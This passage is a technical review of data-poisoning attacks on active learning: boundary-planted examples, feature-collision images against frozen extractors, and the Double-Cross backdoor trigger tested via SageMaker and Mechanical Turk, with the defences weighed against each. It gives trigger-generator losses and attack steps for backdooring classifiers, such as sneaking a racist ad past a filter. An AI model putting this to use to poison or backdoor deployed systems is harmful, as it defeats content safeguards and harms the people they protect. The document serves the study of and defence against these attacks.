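| Uncertainty sampling ($p = 0$) | Worse for about 15 labels, then recovers | Highest error, long delay | Lowest error on digits |
| Mixture, $p$ from 0.25 to 0.75 | Improves as $p$ rises | Improves as $p$ rises | Little difference between values of $p$ |
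| Maximum expected utility ($p = 1$) | Fast start, poor final boundary | Fast start, poor final boundary | Poor final boundary |
| Random choice | Resists the attack, but ends less accurate than the mixtures | Does well | Falls behind on digits |

The best mixture, with $p = 0.75$, used uncertainty sampling for only a quarter of its choices. Its error on the digits fell quickly and steadily despite the attack.

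Pure maximum expected utility gave poor final results with or without an opponent because it picked many examples from the same class. The formula may contribute to this, since it favours labels that confirm the current model's predictions. Uncertainty sampling corrects some of this imbalance, which is another reason to keep it in the mixture.

Random choice resists the attack because a planted example's chance of selection depends only on how many examples are in the pool. But it did comparatively poorly on the digits when no one attacked, so an owner who uses it needs extra labels even if no opponent ever appears.

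A small amount of randomness has a much smaller downside. Lu, Li and Lin found in *A More Robust Baseline for Active Learning* that uncertainty sampling with only 10 per cent randomness performed competitively on many benchmark data sets. The randomness also made uncertainty sampling effective in cases where it would otherwise have failed to beat random choice. The tutorial slides *active learning* give an example of such a failure, in which a learner that always queries nearest its boundary settles at 5 per cent error, however many labels it gets, although 2.5 per cent is possible. The slides' remedy is to give every example some chance $p$ of being labelled and weight each label by $1/p$, much like the correction by Farquhar and colleagues.

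None of this work on randomness included an opponent, and making 10 per cent of the choices at random would offer little protection against one, because the other 90 per cent would still go to the examples nearest the boundary. Even an equal mixture may fail if the opponent can't supply many examples. In the earlier worked example, with 50 planted examples and a budget of 100 labels, an equal mixture would still give uncertainty sampling 50 choices, enough to take every planted example. With $p = 0.75$ it has 25, and the planted share of the new labels falls from a half to about a quarter.

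The opponent in the 2017 experiments also did not adapt to the defence. It planted the candidates with the lowest expected utility, while the learner's second rule selected examples with the highest, so that rule was almost certain not to select the planted ones. An opponent who knew about the mixture could design some examples to score well on expected utility. Random choice can't be exploited this way, so it is the safer second rule against an informed opponent, although the published comparison of mixtures does not test this.

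In their 2019 review, David Miller and colleagues describe a broader mixture that switches at random between several selection rules. Besides the most uncertain example or a random one, a security team might want to label the most unusual example, which could belong to an unknown class, or the one most likely to need action. The team would want these labels anyway, so part of the defence requires no extra labelling. But an opponent can exploit the search for unusual examples, because they are easy to make.

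David Miller and colleagues also recommend an anomaly detector that removes examples unlike the rest of the data, but this defence has the same difficulty. It would probably catch a 5 drawn over a 6, but if the owner hopes to find new kinds of attack in the pool, it may also remove the examples the learner is meant to find.

### Does the attack need wrong labels?

David Miller and colleagues infer from the description of the 2014 attack that the annotator sometimes mislabels the planted examples, and they consider these errors crucial to the attack's success. They concede that the 2014 paper does not state this very clearly. They also call frequent mislabelling unrealistic, because active learning normally assumes an annotator who gives correct labels.

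An invented point near the boundary has no obviously correct label. In the two-feature problem, a planted point 0.1 units to the right of the axis comes from neither cloud. Among natural points at that position, about 60 per cent come from the right-hand cloud and 40 per cent from the left. An annotator could always answer "right", which is the best guess, or answer "right" 60 per cent of the time, which would match the labels of natural points there. Only an annotator who did neither would be mislabelling in the sense of the dispute.

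The annotator in the 2017 experiment always gave the best guess, which helped the learner by removing all label noise from the region where the opponent plants its examples. If the labels there were split 60/40, the damage would probably last longer than 15 rounds, even if the annotator made no mistakes.

The 2017 experiments show that an opponent can slow a learner down without any wrong labels. They do not show lasting damage in the two-feature problem, and David Miller and colleagues expected that mislabelling would make the loss of accuracy permanent. So wrong labels seem important for permanent harm, at least if the opponent only wants to lower accuracy. Zhi and colleagues, who had the narrower aim of planting backdoors, later succeeded with correct labels.

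By 2019, David Miller and colleagues had softened their objection. In a footnote to their review, they call the 2014 assumption reasonable if the annotator is unreliable or is an insider working for the opponent. *Adversarial Active Learning in the Presence of Weak and Malicious Oracles* (2019) presents a method for when a large percentage of the annotators may be lying strategically. But an opponent who controls annotators has less need to plant examples, since the annotators can mislabel natural ones.

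### How much the opponent has to know

The dispute is also about what an attacker could know. David Miller and colleagues point out that in practice nobody knows the true distribution of the data. Anyone who did could work out the best possible classifier directly. They also doubt that an outsider could learn the exact boundary after every round, since this would take intensive probing in the short time between labels. The number of probes needed grows with the number of features, which can reach tens or hundreds of thousands in document and image tasks.

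Their own opponent uses projections of real examples and the learner's estimated probabilities instead of the true distribution. But it still knows the labelled set, the whole pool and the current boundary, so their objection about probing also applies to their own attack. The objection is stronger for the digits, where the boundary has 784 dimensions, than for the two-feature problem in the 2014 paper.

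An opponent who could see a linear classifier's raw scores could calculate its 784 weights and its offset from 785 well-chosen queries, but would have to repeat this after every retraining. An opponent who saw only the final answers would need many more queries. David Miller and colleagues discuss earlier work that copied the classifiers behind commercial prediction services with perhaps ten thousand or more random queries. They argue that a service could easily spot such queries because they look nothing like real data.

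A rough estimate of the boundary may not be good enough either. In the two-feature problem, the nearest of 190 natural examples lies on average about 0.05 units from the best boundary. If a planted example missed the learner's boundary by more than that, the learner would often choose a natural one instead. With ten times as many natural examples, that distance would shrink to about 0.005. The opponent could compensate by planting several examples along slightly different lines, but the larger number of planted examples would be easier to notice in the pool.

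The experiments are therefore best read as a worst case. They measure what an opponent with full knowledge can do to a small linear model, but not how quickly the effect fades as that knowledge gets less precise.

### Checking labels and annotators

*Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) presents a defence for owners who cannot trust all their annotators. The defence changes how the learner chooses examples and what happens after labelling.

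The learner sorts the pool into clusters and chooses the examples in each cluster that are farthest from any labelled example. It ignores closeness to the decision boundary, so planting an example there doesn't make it more likely to be chosen. An opponent who knew this rule would instead plant examples far from the labelled data. The learner also trains on slightly altered copies of its labelled images, including copies altered to fool the current model, which adds training data without requiring more labels.

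After each retraining, the owner measures accuracy on a test set that the opponent cannot see. If accuracy has dropped by more than a set threshold, three other annotators relabel the newest examples. The owner discards any example on which they disagree. If they agree with one another but not with the original annotator, the owner trusts that annotator less.

Lin and colleagues chose three annotators by calculating the chance that at least one of them is right. People label CIFAR-10 images correctly about 93.9 per cent of the time, so the chance that all three are wrong is $0.061^3$, or about 0.02 per cent. But the owner keeps an example only if all three agree. If they make mistakes independently, all three are right only $0.939^3$, or about 83 per cent, of the time. The owner would then discard up to 17 per cent of a suspect batch even if nothing was wrong with it, and would discard ambiguous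 images most often.

To test the defence, they reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes, airplanes and frogs, with 3,000 training images and 2,000 test images. They compared the defended learner with one that chose images at random, running each comparison 30 times. The target was 89 per cent accuracy, which the model reached when trained on the full set. When all the annotators were honest but made mistakes 5 per cent of the time, the defended learner needed 572 labels on average, while the random learner needed 1,186.

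They then had one of the 11 annotators maliciously label airplanes as frogs. The defended learner still reached 89 per cent accuracy with about a third of the training images. The random learner stayed between 44 and 52 per cent, even with all 3,000 labels.

The random learner's collapse is surprisingly severe. If the 11 annotators shared the work equally, the malicious one would have mislabelled about 9 per cent of the airplanes, or less than 5 per cent of all images. The random learner may have called nearly every image a frog, which would score about 50 per cent on two equal classes, but it is hard to see why so few wrong labels would cause that. The random learner also had no check on its annotators, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the selection rule from that of relabelling. Relabelling seems the likelier explanation for most of the difference.

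The 2019 review by David Miller and colleagues describes another way to find dishonest annotators. Several people label each item, and a statistical model uses their answers to estimate each person's skill, each item's difficulty and whether each person is honest. The method works without known answers, but including a few test items with known answers helps expose dishonest annotators. It requires several labels per item from the start, whereas Lin and colleagues pay for extra labels only after accuracy has dropped.

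Lin and colleagues also tested planted images designed to resemble one test image in the network's internal representation, so that the model would misclassify that test image. Overall accuracy was similar for both learners, and the defended one needed half as many labels. These results are weak evidence of protection, because such an attack is meant to leave overall accuracy unchanged. Judging the defence would require knowing how often the model misclassified the targeted images.

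They did not test examples planted on the boundary. If such an example were labeled correctly but lowered accuracy enough to trigger a check, the three annotators would review its label. They would probably confirm the label if the image were clear, and the owner would keep the example. The annotators might well disagree about a 5 drawn over a 6, and the owner would then discard it after paying for four labels.

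## Different images made identical to the feature extractor

In the support vector machine experiments, the opponent had to locate the learner's boundary again after every retraining. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) presents an attack that avoids this by targeting a part of the model that retraining doesn't change.

People with little labelled data usually reuse a neural network that someone else has trained on another task, rather than train a large one from scratch. This is a form of transfer learning. They use the network as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers called its feature vector, and train a small classifier to predict the class from that vector. The extractor is frozen if its parameters stay fixed while the classifier learns.

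The image experiments used resnet50, a popular network with more than 25 million parameters, to turn each CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers into 2,048 features. Müller and Böttinger put a one- or two-layer classifier on top and kept resnet50 frozen, because a network that size could easily memorise a training set of about 500 images instead of learning general patterns.

Researchers still build active learners on frozen feature extractors. *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (Nguyen, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen ways of choosing images for a learner that used a frozen DINOv2 extractor and a one-layer classifier.

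The opponent in the 2021 attack can add images to the pool but can't change any labels. It knows which extractor the learner uses, but not the classifier or the acquisition function. Knowing the extractor is a fairly mild assumption, since a few free networks are very widely used and anyone can experiment on a copy. A wrong guess would matter, though, because, as *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out, two images with nearly the same features in one extractor may have quite different features in another.

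### Moving every image to one point

The attack alters images of different classes until the extractor gives them all the same feature vector. To a person they still look like a bird, a horse or a dog, but the classifier receives the same numbers for each of them. Write $f$ for the extractor, $x$ for an original image and $m$ for the feature vector that all the planted images should share. For each image, the opponent looks for a change $d$ to the pixels that solves

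$$\min_d \; \|f(x+d) - m\|_2 + \beta\,\|d\|_2.$$

The first term is the distance between the altered image's features and the shared vector. The second penalises large changes, which an annotator might notice, and the constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The opponent minimises the sum by gradient descent, changing the pixels in small steps that each reduce it.

Müller and Böttinger set $m$ to the zero vector and found that gradient descent converged more easily with this choice. Natural images also rarely have a zero feature vector, so the learner's predictions for the planted images are uncertain before any of them are labelled. They also considered a vector of ones and the average feature vector, but reported that zero worked best.

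Two refinements made the attack more effective. The opponent starts with images whose features are already close to zero, since these need the least change, and takes the same number from each class.

Older feature-collision attacks, such as the one Lin and colleagues tested, targeted a single test image. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes these attacks as being well suited to models that train a small classifier on top of a frozen feature extractor. Müller and Böttinger instead targeted the learner's overall accuracy and its labelling budget.

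### Why the learner keeps choosing them

If a learner can't tell whether an ordinary blurry image shows a cat or a dog, labelling a few similar images usually resolves the uncertainty, and the learner moves on to other images. Müller and Böttinger say that the learner stays uncertain about the planted images because they share features but have different labels. They don't derive this, but a derivation takes only a few lines.

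Suppose the learner has labelled $n$ planted images, of which $n_k$ belong to class $k$. The classifier has to make the same prediction $p = (p_1, \dots, p_M)$ for all of them, because they have the same features. Training minimises the usual loss,

$$L(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} n_k \ln p_k, \qquad \text{subject to } \sum_k p_k = 1.$$

Setting the derivatives equal under the constraint gives $n_k / p_k = n$ for every class, so $p_k = n_k/n$. The best available prediction is just the share of each class among the labelled planted images. If the $M$ classes are equally common, each gets a probability of $1/M$, and the entropy is

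$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{1}{M} \ln \frac{1}{M} = \ln M.$$

For ten classes this is 2.30, the highest possible entropy. Another balanced batch of labels does not change the proportions, so the remaining planted images stay at the top of the ranking.

The derivation also explains why the opponent wants a balance of classes. If it planted only cats and dogs, the entropy would settle at $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and many natural images could outrank the planted images.

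The learner's choice of uncertainty measure makes little difference, so the opponent doesn't have to guess it. A uniform prediction over ten classes maximizes entropy, and it also has the most uncertain possible margin (zero) and least-confidence score (0.9). However, Müller and Böttinger tested only entropy.

For a one-layer classifier the zero vector has a further effect, which can also be derived although their paper does not do so. Such a classifier multiplies the feature vector $z$ by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a bias $b_k$ for each class, and converts the results to probabilities:

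$$p = \text{softmax}(Wz + b), \qquad \text{so } z = 0 \text{ gives } p = \text{softmax}(b).$$

The weights have no effect on the output, which depends only on the biases. Biases usually start at zero, and a small balanced training set barely changes them. The learner's prediction for a planted image is therefore close to uniform from the start, and the opponent doesn't need to know anything about the weights.

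The same applies to what the learner can learn from the label. If $y$ is the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the gradients of the loss for one image are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p-y)\,z^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p - y.$$

When $z$ is zero, the first gradient is also zero, so a label on a planted image shifts the biases slightly but does not change the weights, which the model uses to distinguish a horse from a ship. Balanced labels also pull the biases back towards equality, so the biases end up roughly where they began.

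The argument only partly holds with a second layer. The zero vector still cancels the first layer's weights, but that layer's biases feed into the second layer, whose weights can then change in response to planted labels.

### Three data sets

Müller and Böttinger tested the attack on CIFAR-10, on STL10 (larger photographs, also in ten classes) and on recordings of ten spoken commands such as "yes" and "left". For the recordings, they used YAMNet, a pretrained audio network, as the extractor. The learner started with 20 natural examples and chose 500 more by entropy from a pool that contained 500 planted ones.

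| Data set | Classifier | Planted examples chosen | Expected by chance | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | One layer | 100% | 12.6% | 86.2% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | One layer | 100% | 1.3% | 43.2% | 26.7% |
| Spoken commands | One layer | 100% | 1.6% | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| STL10 | Two layers | 86.0% | 12.6% | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two layers | 83.2% | 1.3% | 42.8% | 34.1% |
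| Spoken commands | Two layers | 99.8% | 1.6% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

On STL10, the one-layer learner chose all 500 planted images and no others. Random choice would have taken about 63 of them, so the learner over-selected them by a factor of about 8. On CIFAR-10, where planted images made up a much smaller share of the pool, the factor was about 77.

The paper's headline success rate is 94.8 per cent, with the planted examples outnumbered 1 to 50. That rate matches the average of the six experiments' selection rates, though none of the six produced it. The 1 to 50 ratio is close to the average across the three data sets, whose ratios ranged from about 1 to 8 on STL10 to about 1 to 77 on CIFAR-10. Selection rates differed clearly by classifier, as the one-layer classifiers selected every planted example and the two-layer ones selected about 85 per cent on images.

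The fall from 86 to about 34 per cent is also the largest of the six. The CIFAR-10 and speech learners had low accuracy even without an attack, so they had less to lose. STL10 with two layers lost 14 percentage points, which would still be serious for a working system but is far less than 50.

The gradient calculation suggests that, with one layer, the planted examples mostly deprive the model of useful labels, whereas Müller and Böttinger describe them as breaking it. The attacked STL10 learner had seen 20 natural images when its accuracy was measured at 34.7 per cent, and the unattacked one had seen 520. With two layers, the attacked learner chose 430 planted images and 70 natural ones, which brought its total of natural images to 90, and it reached 70 per cent. Both results look like what a learner with that few useful labels might achieve even without the planted examples. The published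 results don't include the obvious control, a learner trained on the 20 starting images alone.

If starvation is the main effect, the damage should last only as long as the supply of planted images. A learner with a budget of 2,000 labels would use at most a quarter of them on 500 planted images and could then learn normally from the rest. The opponent needs about one planted image for every label it wants to waste. Each image took between one and two minutes to make on an ordinary processor without a graphics card, so 500 STL10 images would take about 16 hours.

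The collisions were close but not exact. Gradient descent reduced the loss by more than 99 per cent for both image collections and by 98 per cent for the recordings. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the natural examples spread widely while the planted ones fell on a single point.

There is less evidence for the claim that annotators won't notice the alterations. Müller and Böttinger show four pairs of images and published their recordings, but they simulated the annotator and gave each planted example its original label. They didn't test whether people would label the images correctly or find them odd. If people label them correctly, the relabelling check by Lin and colleagues would not help.

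Nobody appears to have published a replication of the attack, or a stronger version of it in 2025 or 2026. Later work on attacking active learners, including that of Zhi and colleagues, instead uses backdoor triggers optimised for selection.

### Retraining or replacing the extractor

Müller and Böttinger describe unfreezing the extractor and training it together with the classifier as a trivial and highly effective defence. The attack depends on $f$ staying the same. Once the extractor can change, training on planted images with different labels pushes their feature vectors apart, and the network becomes less sensitive to the alterations. In their experiments this defence completely removed the effect of the attack, though they give no figures.

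Retraining the extractor requires labelled data, and owners choose a frozen extractor because they have little. A network with 25 million parameters may memorise a training set of a few hundred images. Retraining therefore has to wait until later in the project, and until then the opponent's examples can take up the whole labelling budget. Retraining also takes far more computation than training the classifier alone. Müller and Böttinger did not consider it a satisfactory solution and left the search for a better one to others.

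The attack assumes that the planted images look almost normal and have correct labels, so the money spent on labelling them isn't necessarily lost. A cheaper remedy for an owner who suspects an attack could be to pass the same 500 labelled images through a different frozen extractor and train a new classifier. Since collisions often fail to carry over between extractors, many of those images should become useful again. The opponent could respond by making images that collide in several extractors at once, a method the 2019 work on transferable poisoning describes for its own attack. Nobody seems to have tested the remedy or this response with an active learner.

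The attack is also conspicuous, because five hundred photographs of birds, ships and horses are very unlikely to have practically the same feature vector naturally. An owner could search for such clusters before labelling anything. Diversity-based selection would provide some protection automatically, since after the learner had labelled one planted image, the others would be at almost no distance from it and would rank last. An opponent could get around both defences by using many collision points instead of one, with images from several classes at each, so the defences would probably make the attack harder without ruling it out.

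DINOv2, a newer extractor, normalises its features in the last step, so an image probably cannot have a zero feature vector and the opponent would have to pick another vector. The entropy argument would still hold, since it needs only identical features and balanced labels, but the argument about the weights would fail because it needs $z$ to be zero.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a selection rule that also uses CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, and prioritises images on which the two models disagree. This could backfire if the planted images had identical features only in DINOv2. CLIP might recognise a horse with confidence while the classifier on DINOv2 was uncertain, and the rule would then favour that image for labelling. The rule also selects for variety, but this might not exclude the planted images, because their CLIP features would vary.

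### Choosing by reducible uncertainty

A more principled defence would be to stop asking for labels that can't help. Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the model sees, from epistemic uncertainty, which more labels would remove. A fair coin toss has only aleatoric uncertainty. To a classifier on a frozen extractor, the planted images also appear to have only aleatoric uncertainty, even though a person sees nothing uncertain in them.

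A selection rule called BALD tries to measure the reducible part. It needs several plausible versions of the model, for instance classifiers trained from different starting points, or one classifier run repeatedly with random parts switched off. As *BatchBALD* (2019) explains, the score is high when the combined prediction is uncertain but each version is confident on its own. In the notation of Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, simplified slightly,

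$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}[\pi]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi)\big]}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{reducible}},$$

where $\pi$ is the prediction of one version, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the versions, and BALD ranks examples by $I$.

Suppose every version gives a planted image a probability of 0.1 for each of ten classes. The total and the irreducible part are both 2.30, so BALD scores the image zero. Suppose also that half the versions confidently classify a natural image as a cat and half confidently classify it as a dog. The average prediction is 0.5 for each, so the total is 0.69, while the irreducible part is close to zero. BALD scores this image at about 0.69 and picks it first, whereas entropy would pick the planted one.

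With a one-layer classifier and exact collisions, BALD might never choose a planted image while natural ones remained. If the versions of the classifier that BALD compares differ only in which features they switch off, they all make the same prediction when every feature is already zero. With two layers, the versions could disagree at first, and the learner would probably choose some planted images before balanced labels brought the versions into agreement.

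No published experiment seems to have tested the feature-collision attack against BALD or similar rules, so their resistance to it is only an inference. The nearest evidence comes from pools with many uninformative images but no opponent. In *Synbols*, Lacoste, Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) generated pictures of letters and left the letter out of 10 per cent of them. An entropy learner used 68 per cent of its queries on the empty pictures, while a BALD learner used 4 per cent. With a tenth of the pool labelled, the entropy learner did worse than random choice and the BALD learner did slightly better.

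The two rules did equally well on the version with no missing letters. An owner who compared them only on a clean benchmark would therefore see no reason to spend the extra computation that BALD requires.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports a harsher test, with 1,000 clear handwritten digits mixed in with 60,000 ambiguous ones. A learner that used the entropy of a single network never got above 50 per cent accuracy. One that looked for images whose features were unlike those of its training data reached 70 per cent with 240 labels. BALD's measure, computed from three networks, also did well. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) repeated the test with several final layers on one shared network, and these did about as well as separate networks. This is encouraging for owners of frozen extractors, because they could train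 several small classifiers with little compute.

These results may not carry over to photographs. Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 for the estimates of reducible and irreducible uncertainty. They estimate that the unavoidable correlation in that collection is at most 0.45. If the reducible estimate is high whenever the irreducible one is, BALD would rank some planted images highly after all.

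An opponent who knew about the rule could also target it directly. *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (2021) shows that small changes to an input can maximise a model's reducible uncertainty. Those changes were meant to make a model that had finished training misclassify the input. The method uses the model itself, so an opponent who knew only the extractor would need a substitute classifier. The attack would also become less effective as the learner collected labels for similar images, because those labels lower the reducible uncertainty. The opponent would then have to keep finding new kinds of images on which the model is uncertain.

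## The Double-Cross attack and its test on Amazon SageMaker

In the feature-collision attack, planted images waste labels because the learner can learn almost nothing from them. An opponent who wants to install a backdoor needs images that the learner both selects and learns from. In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) showed how an outsider could make such images without access to the model's internals. They named the attack Double Cross because it has to manipulate both the learning algorithm and the human annotators.

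Their example is a classifier that screens image ads and blocks inappropriate ones, such as racist ads. Its owner retrains it regularly because new kinds of ads keep arriving. When the classifier is unsure about an ad, the system sends it to an annotator and uses the label in the next round of training. The attack goes like this:

1. The opponent takes harmless ads and adds the same faint noise pattern, the trigger, to each of them.
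2. The pattern makes the classifier unsure, so the system sends the ads for labelling.
3. The annotators see harmless ads and correctly label them "acceptable".
4. Retraining teaches the classifier to associate the pattern with "acceptable".
5. The opponent adds the pattern to a racist ad, and the classifier lets it through.

The opponent can then reuse the pattern on any other ad. The ad filter is an illustration, and the experiments instead used classifiers for everyday photographs and house numbers.

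The opponent doesn't know the classifier's architecture or parameters and can't change labels or interfere with training. It can only submit images and see how the classifier responds. In the grey-box version, it sees the confidence scores and knows the selection rule. In the black-box version, it sees only the final answer and doesn't know the rule. Both versions assume less than the later attack by Zhi and colleagues, which gives the opponent the model's parameters.

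The simulated learner is stream-based and sends an image for labelling whenever the margin between its two highest class probabilities is below 0.3. Most earlier backdoor triggers, such as a small square in one corner, were not designed to get images selected this way. A classifier may be very confident that a cat with a square in the corner is a cat, in which case the learner discards the image.

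### Training a generator to make the trigger

The trigger comes from a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into a noise pattern. The opponent adds the pattern to an image pixel by pixel, and trains the generator with a loss that penalises patterns that are too visible or that leave the classifier confident.

The visibility penalty depends on the pattern's magnitude, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. For ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues allowed magnitudes between 10 and 30. The upper limit keeps the pattern faint, and the lower limit stops the generator from shrinking it to nothing, which would make it useless.

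If a pattern is outside this range, the opponent records the penalty and doesn't query the classifier. Otherwise it adds the pattern to an image of the target class, submits the result and computes a selection loss:

$$\ell_{\text{grey}} = 100\,\big(p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{black}} = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the classifier's answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

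The grey-box loss is the margin multiplied by 100, so the opponent directly minimises the quantity that the learner uses for selection. For a whole batch of images, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{i \in V} m_i + \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q} \ell_i,$$

where $V$ contains the images whose patterns were outside the permitted range, $m_i$ is the visibility penalty and $Q$ contains the images that the opponent submitted. Suppose that in a batch of four, one pattern is too strong and has a penalty of 3, while the other three images have margins of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60. The grey-box loss is then $3 + 100 \times 0.90/3 = 33$.

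The formula adds up the visibility penalties but averages the selection losses because being noticed is worse for the opponent than being ignored. If the learner ignores a planted image, the opponent can submit another, but an annotator who notices a strange pattern may expose the whole attack.

A black-box opponent can't see the margin, so it takes a wrong answer as a sign of low confidence. Suppose the classifier is 90 per cent sure that an image shows a Rottweiler. As a pattern lowers that probability, the margin shrinks until another breed becomes equally likely, and then the answer changes. A wrong answer means the image has crossed the decision boundary, and if the pattern is faint, the image is probably still close to that boundary.

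The black-box loss is a crude signal of whether the learner will select an image. An image with probabilities of 0.45 for Rottweiler and 0.40 for Dobermann has a margin of 0.05 and would be an excellent planted example, yet it receives the full loss of 10. If the classifier wrongly gives Dobermann 0.85 and Rottweiler 0.05, the loss is zero, even though the learner would discard the image. But the black-box loss doesn't depend on a particular uncertainty measure. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues acknowledge that guessing the wrong selection rule could weaken the grey-box attack.

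The generator improves the attack, but a simpler trigger also works to some extent. In the Rottweiler example, a plain noise pattern about as faint as the generated trigger succeeded around 60 per cent of the time.

### Why the opponent reuses one trigger and strengthens it later

Once the opponent has a good trigger pattern, it adds the pattern to every planted image. These images all belong to the target class but show different scenes, so the trigger is a consistent extra clue to the class.

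A simplified calculation shows why this works. Let $w$ be the weights that the classifier's last layer uses to score the target class, $u_i$ the features of planted image $i$ without the trigger, and $t$ the features that the trigger adds. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. One small training step on each of $n$ planted images, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights by about

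$$\Delta w = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)\,u_i \;+\; \eta \left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)\right] t.$$

The last term always points along $t$ and grows with every planted image. If each image had a different trigger, their contributions would point in different directions and largely cancel out.

Because of the factor $1 - p_i$, images the classifier is unsure about also change it the most. An image with $p_i = 0.4$ has 60 times the weight of one with $p_i = 0.99$. So the low confidence that gets a planted image selected also increases its effect on training.

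When the opponent later uses the backdoor, it can multiply the trigger by a factor $s$. This changes the target class's score by $s\,(w \cdot t)$, so once training has made $w \cdot t$ positive, doubling $s$ doubles the increase in the score. The calculation assumes that the trigger adds the same features to every image and that the rest of the network stays fixed, neither of which is exactly true of a real network.

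A strong trigger pattern would be risky during training because an annotator examines each planted image. At test time the image needs no label, so the opponent can make the pattern brighter. For the Rottweiler class, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues multiplied the generated pattern by 2.5 for training and by up to 10 for testing. With ads, the brightness would still be limited, since people eventually see the ad and might find it oddly grainy.

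### Results in simulation

In the ImageNet experiments, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 classifier, with 12 randomly chosen target classes. In the best settings, the retrained classifier gave the opponent's label to more than 90 per cent of the images with the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. They also tested the black-box attack on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits from Google Street View.

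| Data set | Opponent's knowledge | Rounds of retraining | Attack success rate | Planted images per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Grey-box and black-box | Usually 1 | Above 90% in the best settings | Less than 0.1% of all training images |
| CIFAR-10 | Black-box | 50 | 67.67% on average | 28, with 5,000 images in the target class |
| SVHN | Black-box | 50 | 48.14% on average | 283, with 7,326 images in the target class |

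The figure of less than 0.1 per cent understates the scale of the ImageNet attack because the planted images were concentrated in one class. In the Rottweiler experiment, 778 planted images entered a training set of about 1.2 million. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, averaging about 1,280 images each, so if the Rottweiler class was of average size, more than a third of the Rottweilers in that round carried the trigger.

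An ad filter would have far more images in its target class, since most ads are presumably acceptable. If the training set held 600,000 acceptable ads, 778 planted ones would make up only about 0.1 per cent of the class. The CIFAR-10 test is closer to this situation, because the images planted in each round equalled about 0.6 per cent of the target class. The attack worked there too, but less reliably and only after many rounds.

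The success rate also varied between classes, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10, where the rate for airplanes was 85 per cent. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found it harder to make faint triggers for small images. They tuned the settings only for the CIFAR-10 cat class and reused most of them for every other class and for SVHN, so more tuning might have produced higher rates. Classifier size made no clear difference. Success rates on four networks with 20 to 56 layers ranged from 64 to 82 per cent, and the largest network had the second highest rate.

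Repeated retraining helped the opponent. In the Rottweiler experiment, 256 planted images in each of two rounds worked better than 512 in a single round. With another class, toy terriers, a weaker trigger reached high success rates when the opponent planted it over more rounds. An opponent can therefore keep each round's contribution small.

In these simulations the learner trained on each planted image once and then discarded it. A pool-based learner keeps its labelled examples and retrains on them every round, which would probably strengthen the backdoor. The attack could also slow down as it succeeds, because once the classifier associates the trigger with the target class, it should become more confident about new planted images, and uncertainty sampling should select fewer of them.

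### Half a million queries

Training a generator took up to about 520,000 queries to the classifier, which matches 400 passes (the default) over about 1,300 images. The actual number was lower because the opponent skipped the query whenever a pattern was outside the permitted range. Stopping early did not necessarily weaken the backdoor, but it made the trigger more visible, and how well stopping early worked depended heavily on the generator's starting point.

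Half a million queries might go unnoticed at a large image-recognition service, but that would be a lot for one advertiser to submit. At one submission per second, it would take about six days. The owner could also retrain the classifier during that time, which would change the margins that the generator had learned to reduce.

Another problem is that the ad filter may treat every submitted ad as a candidate for labelling. It could then send annotators thousands of images with half-finished triggers while the generator was still learning. Because their patterns would differ, these images would do little to install the backdoor and might alert the owner. The threat model doesn't rule this out, since the opponent can query the classifier and submit images for retraining, possibly through the same channel.

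### What happened on SageMaker

In June 2020, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested their images on Amazon SageMaker, a cloud platform for building machine-learning systems. SageMaker could send images to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. An ethics board approved the experiment, and the researchers attacked only their own ResNet50 model, so the attack affected no other customers.

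SageMaker's default code selected images by margin, with a threshold of 0.5, which is less strict than the 0.3 used in the simulations. All the planted images therefore qualified for labelling. This part of the test showed little new about the images, because any image with a margin below 0.3 for a given model also has a margin below 0.5. It did show that the rule used in the simulations resembled the default on a real service.

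The labelling part of the test was more informative. The researchers prepared two sets of 500 images, one with grey-box triggers and one with black-box triggers. Each set had 100 images from each of five classes. In three classes (recreational vehicles, Rottweilers and crayfish), 35 of the 100 images carried a trigger. The other two, hummingbirds and great grey owls, had none. Across both sets, 210 images carried a trigger and 790 were clean.

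Three workers labelled each image by choosing one of the five classes or "unsure". The instructions followed SageMaker's guidelines and did not mention possible attacks. All 3,000 answers came back in less than an hour. The planted images received the label the opponent wanted in 98.1 per cent of cases, and the clean images received the correct label in 99.1 per cent.

The gap of one percentage point is about two of the 210 planted images. Only four planted images did not get the desired label. All four showed crayfish, and their final label was "unsure". This is good evidence that people can still recognise the object behind the noise.

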